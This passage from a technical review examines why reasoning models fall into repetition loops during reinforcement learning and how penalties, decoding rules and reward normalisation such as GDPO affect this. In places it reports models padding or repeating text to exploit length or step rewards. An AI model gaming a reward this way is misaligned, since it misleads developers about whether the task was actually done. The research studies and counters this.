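MiniMax also stopped loops while the model was still writing. During reinforcement learning, complex prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive responses, which produced large updates and threatened to destabilize training. Matching repeated strings did not work well because the loops varied too much. But the probability of each token rose sharply once the model entered a loop, so MiniMax halted a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99.

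The idea has a precedent in *Nougat* (2023), which describes a model that converts pages of academic documents into text. The model got stuck repeating itself on 1.5 per cent of test pages, sometimes alternating between two sentences with small changes that exact matching would miss. Its repetition detector uses the score of the most probable token instead of matching words.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) explains why such loops often don't end on their own. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a total probability such as 0.95. When the loop's next token reaches that threshold alone, the sampler discards every alternative, so the model cannot leave the loop by chance until that token's probability falls below the threshold.

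MiniMax's threshold is conservative. If each token of ordinary text had a 99 per cent chance of having a probability above 0.99, independently of the others, 3,000 in a row would do so about once in 12 trillion attempts. A false alarm is most likely when a task requires copying a very long passage. A four-token loop runs 750 times before the rule stops it, but this still uses far fewer tokens than letting the loop run to MiniMax's initial limit of 40,000.

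A single less certain token restarts the count, so the rule probably misses loops that repeat near-synonyms, like those in PURE. Responses stopped by the rule also never reach the length limit, which lowers the cut-off share even if the model loops as often as before, so early stops need to be counted separately.

Duan and colleagues try to predict a loop before it forms. Loops of repeated sentences tend to follow a surge of sentences in which the model reconsiders its work, and this surge shifts the model's activations. Their method adds up small deviations over time and warns when the sum passes a threshold. It could prevent more repeated text than MiniMax's rule, but useful rechecking may cause a similar shift, so a developer would need to know its false-alarm rate.

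### Loops without an auxiliary reward

*Wait, Wait, Wait* tested open reasoning models on AIME problems with greedy decoding. Most had learned their reasoning by imitating a larger model's solutions, so no reward term had acted on them in that stage. They looped often anyway:

| Model | Loop rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
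| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B, the model that OpenThinker3 imitates | 4 |

The teacher, QwQ-32B, rarely looped, so the students can't simply have copied its loops. The paper attributes most of their looping to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher moves forward 70 per cent of the time and goes back to restate something 30 per cent of the time. The student hasn't learned which of five possible next steps is right, so it splits the 70 per cent evenly and gives each step 14 per cent. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 30 per cent. If the student always picks the most probable action, it goes back every time. The researchers trained small models on a maze-like puzzle with these probabilities, and the models did loop in this way.

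In this account, loops should be more common on hard problems, and for most of the models they were. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would present it, which happened more on problems they could solve. A round of reinforcement learning barely changed Phi-4's loop rate, which went from 43 to 45 per cent.

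Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, removed most of the loops. The students' responses were still longer than the teacher's, so the errors in learning probably remained.

The type of loop also matters. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logic puzzles. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements:

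| Model | Digit loops (%) | Statement loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base, trained only to predict text | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tuned to follow instructions | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | 17.1 | 44.9 |

Digit loops were about equally common in all four, so we can learn little from them about reasoning or rewards. Statement loops were much more common in the reasoning models. Duan and colleagues find no link between looping and model size, whereas *Wait, Wait, Wait* finds that larger models loop less. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because on LoopBench the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs do loop less as they get larger, from 62 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50 per cent at 32 billion, though the Qwen3 models stay near 30 per cent at every size.

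*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reasoning data can cause loops. It fine-tuned three models to review stories, either on the reviews alone or on the same reviews preceded by reasoning. The models trained on reviews alone nearly always finished. In the runs with reasoning, 3,551 of the 4,007 failures contained loops that restated the same short points. MiniMax likewise found that its synthetic reasoning problems made outputs repetitive during training, and used fewer of them. If a developer adds a reward term and new training data at the same time, any change in the loop rate may come from the data.

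### Repetition that fell under both rewards

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO without checking its answers. A response earned 1 for putting valid mathematics in an answer box, plus a length reward that rose from 0 to 1 at half the length limit, then fell to −1 at the limit. A response in the wrong format could earn at most 0 in total. A second run used an ordinary accuracy reward.

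The researchers tracked the longest repeated substring on MATH-500 in two runs, one with an accuracy reward and the other with a format-and-length reward. It was high at the start of both runs, mainly because the model wrote one answer box after another, but it dropped sharply within about 15 steps and stayed low. The repetition was therefore present before training, and training with either reward reduced it. Someone who measured only the first few steps of the format-and-length run might have mistakenly attributed the repetition to the length reward.

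The result doesn't show that length rewards are harmless in general. When Xin and colleagues combined the accuracy reward with one that simply rose with length, 52.9 per cent of responses were hitting the length limit by step 54, and accuracy fell. They don't report repetition for that run. Even with the milder length reward, one response they show, to a question about dog walkers, reaches a value the question rules out and then solves the same equation repeatedly. They suggest that such repetition may exploit the length reward.

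An average can hide a small share of looping responses. If the longest repeated substring takes up 5 per cent of a normal response and 90 per cent of a looping one, a loop rate of 2 per cent raises the average from 5 to only 6.7 per cent. The loop rate should therefore appear beside the average.

### An experiment that could assign the blame

A fair test needs four kinds of run, with and without the auxiliary term and with and without the repetition penalty. All of them should start from the same model and use the same data, number of updates, length limit and KL penalty. The results might look like this (invented numbers):

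| | No repetition penalty | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term | 4% loops, 50% accuracy | 2% loops, 51% accuracy |
| With the term | 12% loops, 50% accuracy | 3% loops, 53% accuracy |

Here the term raises looping by eight points without the penalty and by one point with it. Measuring only accuracy would miss this, because accuracy without the penalty is 50 per cent whether or not the term is present. Xiao and colleagues ran all four combinations for their visual score but reported only accuracy. Rui and colleagues ran a control without their length term but did not test the penalty alone.

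Each combination also needs several random seeds, which change the order of the data and the sampled responses. Collapses can be sudden, and some runs may collapse whatever the reward. Suppose half of all runs collapse, with or without the term. If one run with the term is compared to one without it, there is a 1 in 4 chance that only the run with the term collapses. With three seeds each, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all three runs with the term collapse and none of the others do. More test questions would not help, because they reduce the uncertainty about one trained model but not the variation between runs.

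Varying the term's weight is less informative than removing the term. Under GRPO, much of the weight cancels out, so the term may still cause looping even if the loop rate stays the same across weights. A more informative control keeps the term but shuffles its scores among the rollouts in each group. The scores then vary as much as before but no longer depend on what a response contains. If the model loops as much with shuffled scores as with real ones, noise in the updates is the likelier cause. If it loops only with the real scores, the term probably rewards something about repetitive text.

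Researchers should measure repetition from the first step onwards, both with greedy decoding and at the temperature used in training. They should also report the type of loop. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* illustrates this with two rewards based on a grading rubric, one of which applies it step by step:

| Model | Loop rate (%) | Accuracy, looping (%) | Accuracy, not looping (%) | Self-correction phrases per response |
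|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.8 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 0.9 |
| Rubric reward | 48.1 | 24.2 | 53.4 | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 26.5 | 42.5 | 52.8 | 14.8 |

Training with the plain rubric reward lowered the loop rate by about nine points, but it apparently replaced a mostly harmless kind of repetition with a harmful one. The untrained model averaged less than one self-correction phrase per response, so nearly all its "loops" must have been repeated headings or paragraphs, and those responses were more accurate than the rest. After training, the average was 25 such phrases, and looping responses were less than half as accurate as the others. Without a run on the accuracy reward alone, the table can't show whether the rubric caused this change.

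Checks that take less compute can show beforehand which reward term is worth testing with training runs. Gao and colleagues inserted repetition, and OpenAI compared outputs with and without "goblin", to test whether a reward favoured the behaviour. A reward can favour behaviour that the model never learns, so only the training runs can show whether the term caused the behaviour.

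## Repetition penalties and other corrections

Developers who have traced repetition to a reward term can penalise the repetition or change the term. A penalty is easier to add because developers don't need to know why the model repeats itself. However, a repetition penalty is itself an auxiliary reward term and can have side effects. In one experiment, it lowered average accuracy by more than seven points.

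### How an n-gram penalty works

Suppose a model writes "the angle is 30" three times in a row. The usual penalty takes five steps:

1. List every run of three consecutive words. The twelve words contain ten such runs.
2. Count the distinct runs. There are four: "the angle is", "angle is 30", "is 30 the" and "30 the angle".
3. Divide the distinct runs by the total, which gives 0.4.
4. Subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.6.
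5. Multiply by the maximum penalty. If the maximum is −1, the response loses 0.6.

Yeo and colleagues added a repetition penalty to their Cosine Reward and applied it to the repeated tokens themselves. Whenever their program finds an n-gram that has already occurred in the response, it subtracts a fixed amount at each token in that n-gram. With three-word n-grams and their penalty of 0.05, the first copy of a phrase is not penalized. If the next eight words repeat it, the program subtracts 0.05 for each, or 0.40 in total.

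The two penalties are similar for a short loop but not for a long one:

| Copies of "the angle is 30" | Share of repeated runs, maximum −1 | 0.05 per repeated word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 10 | −0.89 | −1.80 |
| 100 | −0.99 | −19.80 |

Under the first formula, a model that has already written ten copies can write ninety more and add only 0.1 to its penalty. This is a weakness if every copy adds reward. In the run by Gao and colleagues, empty steps added more than 140 points, so a penalty of at most 1 would have made no difference. The per-word penalty grows with the length of the loop, but it can also far exceed an accuracy reward of 1.

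A single repetition penalty applied to the whole response also penalizes any sound reasoning that came before the repetition began. Penalizing the repeated tokens individually can largely avoid this.

### Thresholds, flat penalties and restated ideas

Good reasoning also reuses short phrases. The proof by cases in the previous section has 64 per cent distinct three-word runs, so it would lose 0.36, while the loop it was compared with would lose 0.45. GRPO can turn much smaller differences into large advantages. If four answers tie on accuracy and their penalties are −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.12, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73 because it reused slightly more phrases than the others.

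Longer n-grams reduce this problem. Yeo and colleagues used 40-token n-grams, and neither of those 24-word texts repeats a sequence that long, so their penalty would not apply to either.

Another solution is to ignore repetition below a threshold. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, when they trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. As printed, their formula doesn't subtract the threshold, so the penalty jumps from zero when repetition passes it. With a hypothetical threshold of 20 per cent, a response with 19 per cent repeated runs would lose no reward, and one with 21 per cent would lose 0.21 times the penalty's weight.

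*T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole reward with −1 if a response contains repetitive n-grams, exceeds the length limit, or contains garbled or mixed-language text. This is much harsher on correct answers than the proportional penalty, under which a correct answer that loses 0.6 still gets 0.4, more than a wrong answer without repetition. The flat rule gives that correct answer −1, less than a wrong answer that avoids all these faults. It therefore leaves no incentive to repeat text on the way to a right answer, but a correct response flagged by mistake drops from 1 to −1.

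Repetition should be counted differently for agents, because an agent that calls the same tool ten times may introduce each call with the same sentence. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that uses visual tools to answer questions about maps and other images. They penalised repeated characters, words and long passages, and adjusted the penalty for repeated sentences for the number of turns.

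None of these n-gram counts detects a loop that changes its wording, so Nie and colleagues added a second penalty based on meaning. Their main auxiliary term gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the supplied text supports it and −1 if not, and the model had learned to write true sentences that added nothing. For each new sentence, the program finds the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the new sentence is supported, its reward is reduced by 0.2 for the first restatement, 0.4 for the second, and so on. After five restatements of the same sentence, the model gets no reward for another.

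A model could still avoid most of this penalty by rewording gradually, so that each sentence resembles the one just before it more than any other. Each restatement would then count as the first for its closest match and lose only 0.2. The penalty still works better than an n-gram count against the near-synonyms that Cheng and colleagues saw.

### Runs with and without a penalty

Some developers, such as Adly and colleagues, adopt a penalty without testing it separately. Five studies do compare accuracy with and without one:

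| Study | Other auxiliary term | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rui and colleagues | Length | 13.3 | 55.6 |
| Nie and colleagues | Support for each sentence | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Hou and colleagues | None apart from a KL penalty | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Visual score | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Brevity | 62.2 | 54.8 |

The studies use different tests, so figures are comparable only within a row. The penalty helped most where the model would otherwise have filled every response with repeated text, and it helped little with the visual score.

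The result from Nie and colleagues is the most reliable of the gains, because they averaged five runs. Removing the n-gram penalty lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and the share of answers supported by the text by 5.7 points, and the model became prone to loops. Removing the penalty on restated ideas cost only 1.2 and 1.9 points. (Their accuracy measure is an F1 score, which gives partial credit.)

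Hou and colleagues tested their flat rule only as a whole, so the gain may come as much from the deductions for overlong or garbled text as from the one for repetition. Without the rule, responses became much longer after about 100 training steps. By step 120, 16.3 per cent of them exceeded the length limit, compared with 1.6 per cent with the rule. Accuracy was almost the same in both runs up to step 80, so a shorter comparison would have shown no benefit.

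### A penalty that lowered accuracy

The last row of the table comes from *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025), which aims to shorten a model's reasoning. During training, the program records the shortest correct response to each question so far. A later correct response gets a bonus if it is shorter than the recorded one and loses reward if it is longer. A wrong response never gets the bonus but can lose reward for length.

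In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems. The reward also included a penalty, with a weight of 1.0, equal to the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.65 | 79.15 | 29.38 | 7,710 |
| Accuracy reward only | 84.40 | 82.15 | 31.15 | 5,674 |
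| Accuracy and length | 79.08 | 81.05 | 26.56 | 3,937 |
| Accuracy, length and repetition penalty | 73.57 | 73.05 | 17.71 | 3,394 |

The penalty made responses shorter but lowered scores by 5.5 points on GSM8K, 8.0 on MATH-500 and 8.9 on AIME, where the model gave a third fewer correct answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong. They don't report repetition rates, so it is unclear how much repetition there was to remove.

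Their reward formula suggests how a strong penalty could do this. They designed the length term so that a right answer, which earns at least 0.3, always beats a wrong one, which earns at most 0. The repetition penalty breaks this guarantee. For example, a long right answer that earns 0.3 drops to −0.3 if 60 per cent of its tokens lie in repeated runs. A short wrong answer that earns 0 drops only to −0.2 if 20 per cent of its tokens do, so it gets the higher reward. Training used only two rollouts per question, and in a group of two, GRPO gives the answer with the higher reward the same advantage however small its lead.

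On questions the model has never solved, there is no correct response to compare lengths with, so the length term is 0. The repetition penalty alone then determines which of two wrong answers gets the higher reward. Long reasoning is likely to repeat more three-token sequences, so the model may learn to give up sooner on these questions. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the large relative loss on AIME.

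They suggest using longer n-grams and a lower weight. A weight below 0.3 would restore the guarantee that right answers score higher than wrong ones, but on the unsolved questions the weight cancels out. A lower weight may also help little in practice. When they reduced the weight of the length term from 1 to 0.5 and 0.1, average accuracy fell from 62.2 per cent to 59.6 and 59.0 per cent respectively, and they suspect GRPO's normalisation is the cause. Longer n-grams are the more promising change, because ordinary mathematical phrases would then not be penalised.

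### Penalties during generation

A decoding penalty changes which tokens the model picks during generation without changing the model itself. The frequency penalty, a common type, lowers a token's score further each time the token appears. This discourages loops, but also tokens that a calculation must repeat, such as equals signs and variable names.

Ginart and colleagues designed their Lempel-Ziv penalty to avoid this. It lowers a token's score more when a compressor could encode the token in fewer bits as part of a copied passage. The penalty is therefore large for the next word of a long copied sentence and small for an isolated equals sign. They report that reasoning models could then use greedy decoding without looping or losing accuracy, which standard decoding penalties did not achieve.

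A repetition penalty may be the best option for someone who has only a finished model. But the model still tends to loop, and this will show again wherever it runs without the penalty. If training has also taught the model to restate facts instead of reasoning from them, blocking the repeated words won't restore the reasoning.

Developers can also change how they sample rollouts during training, which affects what the model learns. Hou and colleagues found that training often collapsed after a few steps at temperatures of 1.0 or below. They suggest that once the model starts to repeat itself, a low temperature makes it hard to sample a coherent response, so training has nothing better to reward. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.2 per cent on MATH-500 when trained at a temperature of 0.9, 86.4 per cent at 1.2 and 84.6 per cent at 1.3.

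Min-p sampling excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. At a temperature of 1.2, it made repetition worse and lowered accuracy to 78.8 per cent. The unlikely tokens it excludes may be the ones that would have broken a loop.

### Paying a term only on right answers

Correcting the original reward term removes the incentive to repeat, whereas a repetition penalty has to outweigh that incentive. Clip and Delta correct step scores by limiting how much reward extra steps can add, and lowering a term's weight during training limits how long it influences the model. A more widely applicable correction is to give the auxiliary reward only when the final answer is right.

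The model can then no longer gain reward by padding an answer to a question it cannot solve. When all the answers in a group are right, the auxiliary term alone still determines the differences in reward between them.

The correction therefore would not have prevented the collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw, in which the repetitive responses had correct answers. It also discards information. With a visual score, for example, a response that describes the image accurately but then makes an arithmetic error would get no credit for the description. Rewarding such descriptions could improve the model's visual accuracy on questions it can't yet answer.

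Liu and colleagues compared this correction with lowering the weight of the length reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built from R1's outputs, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The share of AIME responses over the limit clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

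Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, and the share of AIME responses over the limit rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. But accuracy fell slightly on three of the four other benchmarks, so the average over all five stayed at 68.3 per cent.

Nie and colleagues set a stricter condition on their sentence rewards. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1, whether or not the supplied text supports the sentence it belongs to. Because −1 is already the lowest possible reward, their repetition penalty can't reduce it further and so affects only responses with right answers.

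### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, who work mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, normalise each reward before adding them up, not after. They call this method GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). With two rewards, r and b, and weights w and v, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = w · (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r) + v · (b_i − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

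GDPO then normalises these advantages again over the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable when a developer adds more rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

The four-rollout example from the first section shows the difference. Accuracy has weight 1 and the auxiliary score has weight 0.1. The table leaves out the batch step.

| Group of four rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
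|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, no auxiliary score | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, one earns the auxiliary score | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.17, −0.06, −0.06, −0.06 |
| One correct, a different one earns the auxiliary score | 1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 | 1.67, −0.40, −0.64, −0.64 |

In the middle row, GDPO gives the wrong answer only a tenth of the advantage that a lone correct answer gets, as the weight of 0.1 implies. The batch step preserves this ratio because it multiplies all the advantages by the same factor. But if hardly any group contains a correct answer, the batch step can still make the wrong answer's advantage large. In a batch where 99 per cent of groups look like the middle row and the rest like the first, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1.23 after this step.

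GDPO does not change the sign of the advantage. In the middle row, the auxiliary score still determines which wrong answer becomes more likely. If that answer is a loop, GDPO reinforces it, but less strongly. In the earlier group of sixteen with one correct answer, the wrong answer that earns the auxiliary score also keeps its small positive advantage.

### When separate normalisation makes noise louder

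GDPO can make matters worse if the auxiliary score is noisy. Suppose one of four answers is correct, both reward weights are 1, and a judge model scores the correct answer 0.50 and the wrong ones 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50. The answer that scored 0.51 is probably no better than the others.

Under GRPO, the 0.01 difference in the judge's scores has little effect compared with the accuracy reward, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.56, −0.59 and −0.59. GDPO divides the judge's scores by their tiny standard deviation, which gives 1.15, 1.15, −1.15 and −1.15, so a wrong answer gets the same advantage as the right one. GRPO magnifies such noise only in groups that tie on accuracy, while GDPO magnifies it in every group where the judge's scores differ at all.

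When GDPO normalises a repetition penalty as a separate reward, a response that reuses slightly more phrases than the others has its tiny deduction turned into a large one. A threshold or a low weight on the penalty therefore matters more with GDPO than with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues see the finer distinctions as a benefit. They argue that GRPO loses information because a rollout compared with one that earns no rewards gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. With two rollouts and equal weights, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 0.71 in both cases, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. However, the finer distinction helps only if the reward scores reflect real differences between rollouts.

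(One of their examples does not work. Three rollouts each earn one of two rewards, two of them the first reward and one the second. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.)

### What the GDPO experiments found

In the tool-calling experiment, which Liu and colleagues repeated five times, GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, while correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was 1.7 points higher on accuracy and 0.6 points higher on formatting.

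In mathematics, they trained three models with equal weights on accuracy and on staying within 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Average of five benchmarks (%): before, GRPO, GDPO | AIME (%): before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7, 51.8, 55.0 | 29.8, 23.1, 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0, 68.3, 68.9 | 55.4, 50.2, 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8, 70.6, 70.9 | 63.7, 54.6, 56.9 |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO on the smallest model, but their averages differed by less than a point on the other two. On AIME, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher on all three models, and it also kept more responses within the length limit. Every model still scored lower on AIME than before training, so GDPO reduced the harm that the length reward did on hard problems but didn't eliminate it.

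The training curves of the smallest model show why. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered more under GDPO. After about 400 steps, accuracy began to fall again under GRPO and the longest responses grew sharply, while accuracy kept improving under GDPO.

The best results came from combining the two corrections. When Liu and colleagues used GDPO and gave the length reward only for right answers, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 per cent and scored 57.7 on AIME, above its starting score of 55.4. On AIME, 12.3 per cent of its responses exceeded the limit, less than half the share under GRPO with the same reward. This suggests that changing what a term rewards solves a different problem from changing how training combines that term with accuracy.

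On programming problems, the benefit of GDPO depended on the number of rewards. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for short correct programs, GDPO raised the average pass rate over four benchmarks from 60.9 to 63.4 per cent. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, pass rates were almost equal with and without GDPO, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

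Liu and colleagues did not measure repetition in these experiments. GDPO may help with loops by weakening the auxiliary term in tied groups, but this has not been tested.

Other developers have started to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a search agent, and *Decomposer* (2026) to a model that turns written music into programs. *Decomposer* points out that when rewards are added together, the one that varies most can dominate, regardless of its intended importance. In the tool-calling task, for example, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, and GDPO puts both on the same scale.

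A common scale does not make two goals equally easy to learn. In *OmniVL-Guard*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to detect forged images, text and video and to locate the forged parts. Each question belonged to a single task, so GRPO already normalised each task's rewards separately. Even so, accuracy at detecting forgeries rose by about 36 points, while the score for locating them in images fell by 0.1.

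Shen and colleagues argue that the easy task dominates because a small change in the model improves the score on that task much more than on the harder ones. They made the rewards for the harder tasks rise more steeply as the score improves, and adjusted the tasks' weights during training. With a curve such as e^(3x), raising the score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds six times as much reward as raising it from 0.2 to 0.3. Detection then improved by 37.5 points and locating forgeries in images by 3.2, with gains of 19.1 points for text and 26.1 for video.
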